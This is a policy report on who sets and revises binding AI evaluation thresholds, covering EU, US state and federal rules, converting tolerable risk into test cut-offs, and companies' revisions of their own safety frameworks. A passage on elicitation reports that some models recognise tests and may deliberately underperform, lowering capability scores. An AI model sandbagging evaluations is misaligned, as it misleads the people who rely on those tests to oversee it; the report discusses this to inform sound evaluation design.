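# Who should set binding AI evaluation thresholds, and how often they should be revised

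## What a binding threshold is and which decisions go into it

A binding evaluation threshold is a cutoff set in law, or in a document the law makes enforceable, that places a duty or restriction on an AI developer once it is crossed. Lawmakers use these thresholds to regulate a small number of very capable AI models without burdening everyone else who builds software. Most people in the field call these frontier models, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the most capable level of their time.

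Rijo, in *Explaining frontier model* (2026), says the term "frontier model" moved from research into policy in 2023. In July of that year, Markus Anderljung and co-authors published a paper on regulating such models, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The European Union wrote a threshold into its AI Act in 2024. A US presidential order added a classified threshold in June 2026, and by the time the American Enterprise Institute published *Regulating the Frontier* in October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted their own frontier laws. Because what counts as the frontier keeps changing, each of these thresholds raises the questions of who should set it and how often it should be revised.

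### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a cutoff based on how much arithmetic goes into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the EU's threshold as 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that any general-purpose model above it has "high impact capabilities".

A capability threshold is a set level of ability in a model, as shown by tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous abilities, has levels called "High" and "Critical" for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Rijo reports that OpenAI classed the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology when it launched the model in August 2025.

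A risk threshold marks the probability and severity of harm that somebody judges too high. The standard example comes from aviation. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the US Federal Aviation Administration wants failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

People care about risk. A dangerous capability is evidence of risk, and a large amount of training compute is weaker evidence of capability. Compute and test scores are therefore proxies that people measure in place of risk. Compute is much easier to measure than capability, but it is further removed from harm.

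### Starting an evaluation and acting on its result

Usually, a compute threshold determines who must evaluate a model, and a capability threshold determines what the developer must do about the results. The *EU AI Act* requires the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP to run model evaluations, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The provider has to test the model because the compute figure alone doesn't show whether it is dangerous. A capability threshold can then determine, for instance, whether the developer may release the model as it stands or must add safeguards first.

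California's law uses both compute and capability thresholds. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers above it with more than $500 million in annual revenue must describe their own capability thresholds, assess their models against them and apply safeguards according to the results. They must also comply with what they have written, so the state can enforce thresholds that companies set for themselves.

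A threshold that triggers an evaluation can tolerate more error than one that decides on release. If the first catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some testing and paperwork. If the second is wrong, either a safe product stays off the market or a dangerous one is released. A crude measure such as compute may therefore be good enough to trigger an evaluation but a poor reason to stop a release. Critics are right that compute does not measure danger, but their objection has much less force against a rule that only requires testing.

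### The lines in December 2026

All five lines below are in enacted law, but two have no legal effect yet. The EU's rules for systemic-risk models began to apply on 2 August 2025, as Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported, and became enforceable a year later. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts on the same day, but some of its main duties start a year later.

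| Line | When it applies | Who set it | Who can change it | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 10^25 FLOP | Since 2 August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Parliament and Council, in the AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act (a rule that Parliament or Council can block) | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California: 10^26 operations | Since 1 January 2026 | State Legislature | State Legislature; the Department of Technology only recommends | Transparency and incident reports; above $500m revenue, also a published safety framework |
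| New York: 10^26 operations | From 1 January 2027 | State Legislature | State Legislature; a new office in the Department of Financial Services recommends | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers |
| Illinois: 10^26 operations | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | General Assembly | General Assembly; the state emergency agency recommends | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |
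| US cyber-capability line (classified) | Order signed 2 June 2026; benchmark due within 60 days | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), under a presidential order | Director of the NSA | The label "covered frontier model" and an invitation to give the government early access |

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the EU's compute line, a route the table omits. It does so on criteria such as the model's number of users, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. The three states use the same number and most of the same wording, but attach different duties to it. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York or Illinois, and only Illinois requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

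The tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and the states' has a large effect on which models are covered. Rijo cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025, and adds that far fewer are above 10^26. So the EU can require a company to fully evaluate a model that California's law does not cover.

The classified line is a borderline case of a binding threshold. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the developer's cooperation voluntary and rules out reading the order as a licensing scheme. A company whose model gets the label may offer the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, or it may decline. The label is not voluntary, however, because no developer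 can opt out of the NSA's assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026).

### Four decisions behind one number

A single figure like 10^25 makes it look as though somebody took a single decision. There are at least four:

1. How much risk is tolerable?
2. Which proxy, and which number on it, should stand for that risk?
3. Has this particular model crossed the line?
4. Did whoever answered that question answer it properly?

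How much risk to tolerate is a value judgement. Better science can narrow down how likely a catastrophe is, but it can't settle how much risk of one people should accept in exchange for the technology's benefits. The experts whom the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought together at the 2025 AI Action Summit accepted this, and the OECD's account of the meeting adds that putting a probability on the threshold can hide how much it depends on values. For example, a threshold of one in a billion looks like a technical result, even though someone had to choose it over one in a million.

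Some AI laws give figures for how severe a harm must be, but not for how probable. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York and Illinois use the same figures. Only the words "foreseeable and material" address probability, and the EU's definition of systemic risk has no figure for either severity or probability. In practice, developers seem to settle much of the probability question when they write their own frameworks, though few people would choose them for that job. There may be good reasons why the laws give no figure for probability. The summit participants noted that AI systems are new, that data on past incidents are scarce, and that a general-purpose system can do harm in too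 many ways to estimate easily. Others at the meeting replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds.

The choice of proxy and number is mostly a scientific judgement, because it depends on which measures predict a model's capabilities and risks. A recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Lawmakers also want thresholds to be practical. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the state's definitions, it has to consider whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will cover them, how simple the test is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all of these criteria, but a proxy could do so and still predict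 harm rather badly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as updating the number.

Choosing the number also involves a value judgment. A lower threshold catches more harmless models and a higher one misses more dangerous ones, and measurement can't settle which mistake is worse. Scientists can say what each threshold would catch, but to choose one they need to know how much a missed danger matters. If the legislature hasn't told them, they will end up deciding that themselves.

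Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a question of fact. For compute thresholds, the state laws add up the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and the developer is usually the only party with those records. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. It may argue that its model is an exception, but under the European Commission's *Article 52* the Commission rejects the argument if the provider has not substantiated it well enough, so the burden of proof lies with the company. It is harder to establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because the result can depend on which tests the evaluators chose and how hard they tried to draw out the ability.

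Somebody may then need to review the finding. A court might consider only whether the decision was lawful and reasoned, or a tribunal might have the power to substitute its own decision. Current law varies widely on this. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can submit a reasoned request for reassessment, but only to the Commission itself. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general has to bring a civil action to penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, so a judge must rule before the developer is fined. Executive Order 14409 creates no right that a developer could enforce against the government. In a post on X quoted by Breaking Defense, Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained of a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

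The same body need not make all of these decisions. Somebody could consistently want a parliament to choose the tolerable risk, scientists to pick the proxy, a regulator to rule on individual models and a court to check the regulator. Existing regimes already divide the decisions in different ways. California's Legislature set the severity of harm and the compute threshold, and left the capability thresholds to companies. The EU's legislature set the first threshold and gave the Commission power over later thresholds and individual models. Under the US order, the director of the NSA sets the cyber threshold after consulting other officials, and the NSA's benchmark shows which models exceed it.

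### The candidates and the tests for comparing them

Six sorts of body could take on some part of this:

- Companies have the models, the training records and the test results, along with a large financial stake in the outcome.
- Legislatures answer to voters, which matters most when the question is how much danger the public should accept.
- Regulators, such as the European Commission with its AI Office, can work on the subject full-time, under powers that a legislature has lent them.
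- Security agencies know about methods of attack that nobody would want to publish.
- Expert panels bring scientific knowledge, usually as advisers; the EU's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model but cannot designate it.
- Courts and appeal tribunals come in after somebody else has decided, and they depend on others for the science.

One test for comparing the bodies that could set thresholds is legitimacy, meaning whether the people who bear the risk have reason to accept a body's decision even when they disagree with it. Technical knowledge also matters, as does independence from both the companies and politicians who want a particular answer for short-term political reasons. Speed matters more here than in most regulation, because a slow body may finish its work on a generation of models after developers have already replaced it. Consistency means treating similar models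 alike, over time and across developers. Openness to challenge means that an affected party can see the reasons for a decision and argue against them before someone with the power to change it.

No candidate does well on all six tests, and how much each test matters depends on the decision. Legitimacy matters most in choosing a tolerable risk, because technical skill gives a laboratory no better claim than anyone else to make that choice. It matters much less in adding up FLOP, which calls for access to the records and no stake in the total. Some of the tests also conflict. Holding hearings and giving reasons take time, so a body that is very open to challenge will tend to be slow. Secrecy lets the NSA use what it knows about real attacks without teaching attackers how to carry them out, but it also keeps outside scientists from finding the mistakes in its benchmark.

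## How a tolerable level of risk becomes a pass mark on a test

Evaluators test a model by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes, which doesn't directly measure the probability of a catastrophe. A regulator that has decided how much risk to tolerate therefore still has to convert that decision into a score. On a test of dangerous abilities, a higher score means the model is more capable of harm, so the pass mark is a maximum. A developer whose model scores above it must add safeguards or withhold the model.

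*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes most of the steps for turning a tolerable level of risk into a pass mark. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is tolerable. It then builds a risk model, which maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. To apply that limit, evaluators also need a test for the ability, a cut-off score and a safety margin.

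| Step | Question | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated harm | How likely may a harm of this size be? | Value |
| Risk model | How could the harm come about, and how likely is each stage? | Scientific, apart from the choice of which harms count |
| Capability | What would a model have to do to push the risk past the limit? | Scientific |
| Test | Which tasks reveal that ability? | Scientific |
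| Cut-off score | What would a model with that ability score? | Scientific |
| Safety margin | How far below that score should the rule apply? | Both: the size of the errors is scientific, but which error is worse is a value judgement |

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt an attack that would kill at least 1,000 people, and each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year. If the regulator tolerates a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, it can allow AI to raise the risk at most fivefold.

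Evaluators can't test for a fivefold increase in risk, so they need to know what a model would have to do to cause one. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a group that reaches a stage has a 1 in 10 chance of getting through it. The group's chance of completing all five is then 1 in 100,000. A model that raised the chance at one stage from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 would multiply the overall chance by five, which is the limit. A model that raised the chance at two stages to 1 in 4 would multiply it by 6.25 and exceed the limit, even though it would help less at each stage.

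Suppose experts judge that a model able to give a group an even chance of succeeding at one stage would complete about half the tasks on a certain test. The cut-off is then 50%.

Much of this depends on numbers that no test of the model can provide. If AI also encouraged more groups to try, doubling attempts to 40 a year, the chance of success could rise only 2.5-fold before the risk reached the limit, so the same regulator would need a lower cut-off. If the regulator tolerated a risk of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the risk would be twice the limit even without AI.

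### What other industries tolerate

Real regulators tend to be stricter than the one in the example. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on a survey of the limits that various industries and countries place on accidents killing 1,000 people or more. The maximum tolerated probability ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. The UK's Health and Safety Executive set the higher limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter, and the Czech Republic applies the lower one to hazardous facilities. The level that regulators call "broadly acceptable" is generally 100 times lower than the maximum.

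The IAPS researchers tentatively suggest that AI companies choose the threshold for their highest safety level from the range of maximum tolerances, and set the threshold for the level below it 100 times lower. Both thresholds would apply to the risk before any safeguards.

The strictest limit in that range is a million times lower than the loosest, so copying other industries gives little guidance. Most regulators nevertheless appear to have done so, according to Koessler and colleagues, who found few that had systematically weighed costs against benefits. Limits differ even within one industry. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that US nuclear operators must keep the risk of reactor failure below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while the French limit is ten times stricter. The Dutch nuclear rule is disproportionately strict on large accidents, requiring an accident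 that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely.

A limit also means little until somebody defines its scope. US regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the overall tolerance about the same. With AI, the limit could apply to each model or to all models combined. If ten developers each reached a limit of 1 in 10,000, the public would face a risk of about 1 in 1,000. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting in Oxford, similarly objects that most discussion concerns individual companies' processes, although society bears the combined risk from all of them.

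### Risk compared with what?

The worked example applied the limit to total risk, including attacks that would have happened without AI. This does not work when the risk without AI is already above the limit. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite an estimate that, even without AI, the chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people is above 1% a year. That is over 100 times the loosest limit in their survey, so every model, even a harmless one, would fail under a limit on total risk.

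The usual alternative is to limit marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to some baseline. In the invented example, limiting only the added risk to 1 in 1,000 would let total risk rise sixfold instead of fivefold.

Both the IAPS researchers and Koessler and colleagues want the risk that AI adds to be stated in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A relative limit also changes with the baseline. If advances in biotechnology made attacks without AI more likely, a rule that allowed AI to add as much risk as already existed would then allow AI to add more.

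People disagree more about which baseline to use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that a shifting baseline can produce a "boiling frog" effect, in which risk climbs without anyone noticing. Suppose each new model raises the risk by 20% over the one before, and evaluators call each rise small. After nine models the risk has grown more than fivefold, which would exceed the limit in the example.

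A baseline tied to a date avoids this. OpenAI uses one for biology, comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. But a developer can fairly reply that holding back its own model achieves little if a rival already sells an equally capable one. That may be true for any one company, but if they all reason this way, none of them will hold back. Koessler and colleagues see the same danger in letting companies count the models they expect from competitors as part of the baseline. A common baseline set by somebody outside the companies would stop each one from choosing the comparison that makes its own model look safest, though it wouldn't fully answer the developer's objection.

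### Trying it with real data

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turned the chain into a six-step procedure:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success at each stage and the damage.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
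4. Pick indicators of AI's help, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how much a given score would change each number in the risk model.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of the overall risk.

Historical data are scarce, so the experts give a most likely value and a range for each number. A computer simulation then draws repeatedly from those ranges to show how widely the overall risk could vary. This is meant to support claims such as "above this score, we can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year", which a regulator could compare with a limit.

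Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried the approach on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and got much further with cyberattacks. They started from an estimate that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year. They compared this with SB 53's figure of $1 billion, but acknowledged that the law's figure is for a single incident and theirs is a yearly total.

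The researchers say that many of their inputs are their own assumptions, and their calculation leaves out defenders' use of AI. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think AI-assisted defence is most mature. Removing all of that harm would still leave about $18 billion. The finding that public access would add more than $1 billion in harm is therefore more robust than the $68 billion estimate, though it also depends on assumptions about how much AI helps attackers.

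Under their proposed cut-off, any model that completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget would trigger stronger safeguards. They didn't derive this rule from the dollar figures, and they say it would stand if those figures changed. They chose it because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and because the difference between never succeeding and sometimes succeeding is easier to defend than a particular success rate such as 5%. That is a reasonable way to choose a trigger, but it means that the amount of harm a regulator is willing to tolerate has no effect on the cut-off.

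Anterola and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet set a defensible cut-off for biological weapons. Criminals attack computers every day, so researchers can check a cyber risk model against records of real attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no comparable record of attempts, success rates or deaths. Researchers have only expert estimates, which they can't check against past attacks.

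There is also no widely validated test that covers every step from planning a biological weapon to delivering it. The best models scored about 52% on a hard virology test on which experts average about 22%, and models have reached the ceiling on written questions about planning. But those tests mostly measure knowledge, while obtaining materials and preparing and delivering a weapon depend more on physical resources and hands-on skill. Because the chances of success at each stage multiply, the overall chance can stay very low however good a model's early advice is. The researchers warn that this may not last, since laboratory automation and biological design tools are reducing the practical obstacles.

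### How finely a test can measure

Suppose the test with the invented 50% cut-off has 100 independent tasks. A score is only a sample of what the model can do, and another 100 tasks of the same kind would give a slightly different one. Near 50%, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100, or 5 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 10 points either way.

A cut-off at 50% therefore can't reliably separate a model whose true success rate is 45% from one whose true rate is 55%. The weaker model would score 50 or more about 18% of the time, and the stronger one would score below 50 about 13% of the time. The margin of error is wider if the tasks are so similar that a model tends to pass or fail them together.

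Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Many real tests are smaller than the one in the example. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to Murray and colleagues' paper, uses two cybersecurity tests with 40 tasks each. At that size, a score near 50% has a margin of about 15 points. The study ranks the tasks by difficulty and measures a model's ability by the hardest one it can solve. This avoids relying on a percentage, but it makes the measurement depend heavily on one task.

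This problem is worse for long, realistic tests, because evaluators can run only a few attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 trials. Anterola and colleagues calculate that this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Their rule needs only one success, which makes it less sensitive to the exact rate. But a model with a true success rate of 10% would still have about a 35% chance of failing all ten trials and not triggering the rule.

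Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose the regulator in the example lowers it from 50 to 40. The model with a true rate of 55% would score below it only about one time in a thousand. But the model with a true rate of 45%, which is below the level that worried the experts, would trigger the rule about 87% of the time, up from 18%.

Whether to accept this depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator that thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should act whenever the chance that a model is over the line is greater than 1 in 100. Koessler and colleagues argue for a larger margin of safety where the harm is more serious or harder to reverse, which seems right for deaths on a large scale. The argument is weaker where the possible harm is modest and crossing the line delays a useful product for a long time.

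### When a model could have done better

A larger test reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if the model could have scored higher under other conditions. Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, includes writing better prompts, supplying tools and allowing more attempts. Caputo and colleagues therefore describe capability tests as giving only lower bounds on what a model can do.

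In the simulated network attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes the task on one budget might finish it on a bigger one. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the rule to fix the budget and the software used to run the test. This would make results comparable between developers, but a well-funded attacker has no reason to stay within the budget. Ziosi and colleagues add that evaluators may test a model with less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have.

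Some models also recognise that they are being tested, and developers have recently reported this more often about their own models. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test may show less than it can do. Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people with biological protocols may be an example. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under a warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Its successor, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues suggest that test recognition could explain the drop. Chance could also explain it, because the trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error. The trials therefore don't establish whether the models really stayed below 2.

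Sampling error can push a score either way, but weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance lower it. This is a good reason to set the cut-off below the score that the risk model suggests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires such a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin must allow for improvements in a model after its assessment, for under-elicitation and for safeguards that fail or that users bypass. They found that companies' frameworks often leave out this margin.

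In the invented example, the regulator might lower the cut-off from 50 to 30, taking off 10 points for sampling error and another 10 for the gains it expects from better tools before the next test. A model with a true success rate of 35% would then usually trigger the rule, and its developer could fairly complain that the model is well short of the ability that worried the experts. The regulator could respond by applying a smaller margin to developers who can show that they tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, which would also reward thorough testing.

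### How much weight the numbers can bear

Each step adds uncertainty, and the total may be large. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum doubts that anyone can yet produce reliable risk estimates for frontier AI, for reasons much like those raised at the 2025 summit. Aviation regulators, by contrast, have data on past flights and understand how aircraft fail. The Forum prefers capability thresholds as a compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds. A binding limit on risk would constrain the Forum's member companies, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but independent researchers share its doubts about risk estimates.

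Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to build and release. Risk estimates should inform those decisions without determining them. For example, a company with good reason to distrust its risk model might keep a capability threshold that is too lax by the model's estimates. If the estimates become more reliable, they could carry more weight.

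One objection to risk thresholds is that, when estimates are this poor, a company can adjust its assumptions until the result falls under the limit. Koessler and colleagues accept that thresholds encourage low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors judge separate stages of an attack, so that no single assessor can easily steer the overall estimate. But a company that sets no limit in advance can decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Outsiders can at least dispute a bad estimate if its assumptions are written down. A capability threshold that a company picks by intuition also depends on a judgement about tolerable risk, but nobody else can see that judgement.

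Caputo and colleagues doubt that anyone can usefully quantify damage to fundamental rights or to the information environment, and they find the severity of losing control of an AI system hard to estimate. For these harms they propose thresholds based on scenarios. The top level is a fully realised harmful scenario, and lower levels are partial versions of it.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is tolerable. The harms would fall largely on people outside the companies, so a company deciding for itself has a reason to accept more risk than the public would. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and that businesses must then prove their products are safe enough.

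A regulator with the authority to choose the limit would still need help turning it into a pass mark. Estimating the risk takes information from both companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on how many people might attempt an attack and with what skills.

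## Thresholds written by companies and enforced by law

Lawmakers have so far let companies write the capability thresholds because companies know the most about what their own models can do. The three state laws make those thresholds enforceable, and the EU achieves a similar result through a code of practice that companies choose to sign.

### What California can reject

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its reasons for updating the framework. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which tests the company should use.

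A company can change its framework without asking permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must keep the unredacted version for five years.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish a compliant framework, for making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, or for breaking the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A court could fine a company that released a model above its own threshold without the safeguards it had promised. The text does not clearly allow a fine for choosing a lax threshold. In the invented example from earlier, experts put the cut-off at 50%, but a company whose published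 framework set it at 90% could release a model scoring 70% without breaking its own rules.

Enforcement also depends on detecting breaches. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who learns that colleagues skipped a test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

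### What the EU can reject

Measure 4.1 of the EU's code, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), requires companies to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk they identify, explain how these thresholds guide their decisions to accept a risk, and justify their approach. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds that companies will often need to use at least the "state of the art" in assessing and reducing risk, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out. Companies still choose their own thresholds, but the regulator can compare their methods with the best available.

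Companies that sign the code are presumed to comply with the matching duties in the AI Act. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign at all. Companies that don't sign still have the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way.

Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The office could presumably reject a threshold that nobody can measure or one that is poorly justified. But Lena points out that the code leaves discretion over what counts as an adequate justification.

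In one of Martino Lena's examples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model sometimes refused requests during capability tests because OpenAI had trained it to refuse dangerous ones. OpenAI cautiously counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model was able but unwilling. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for an equally capable model, and both might describe their scoring as a technical detail. Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, so that it can compare them.

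### How Anthropic changed its own rules

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The original policy's safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The second version, published in October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

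Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It kept its existing safeguards, but the new policy only recommends protection against model theft by the most capable state attackers, which the old policy would have required at a later stage.

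Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. An executive also said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

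The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He conceded that it had been easy to get a different impression.

The earlier versions partly support that reply, because the commitment was conditional, though the original condition was very narrow. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version broadened this to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. According to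 Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic has revised individual thresholds even more often. The changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the company's page of updates record five versions of its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research:

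| Date | Threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: a model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or can dramatically accelerate progress |
| February 2026 | One level: a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that "progress" means AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
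| July 2026 | Excludes cases where AI tools only make up for a slowdown with other causes |

The February change came at an awkward time, two weeks after Anthropic (2026) had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the entry-level-researcher threshold. The company admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged it to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. The change removed both the threshold and that obligation. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding the work, since it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. But nobody outside the company could have made it keep the old threshold while they checked.

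California's law did not prevent any of this. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, would meet the law's requirements and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary. In the same announcement, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that companies couldn't abandon such commitments "quietly". OpenAI also has a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it released in May 2026 to match the three state laws, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. If the state can fine a company for breaking a promise, the company has a good reason to put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document.

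### Exceptions for a riskier rival

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's current policy allows a similar argument based on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of other companies' models. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report.

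Anthropic promises to delay a very capable model in two situations, unless it can make a strong case for the model's safety. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Neither covers a close race with one careless competitor, which is probably when a delay would be hardest to accept. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it may also pause in other cases. Its policy now says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but does not promise to.

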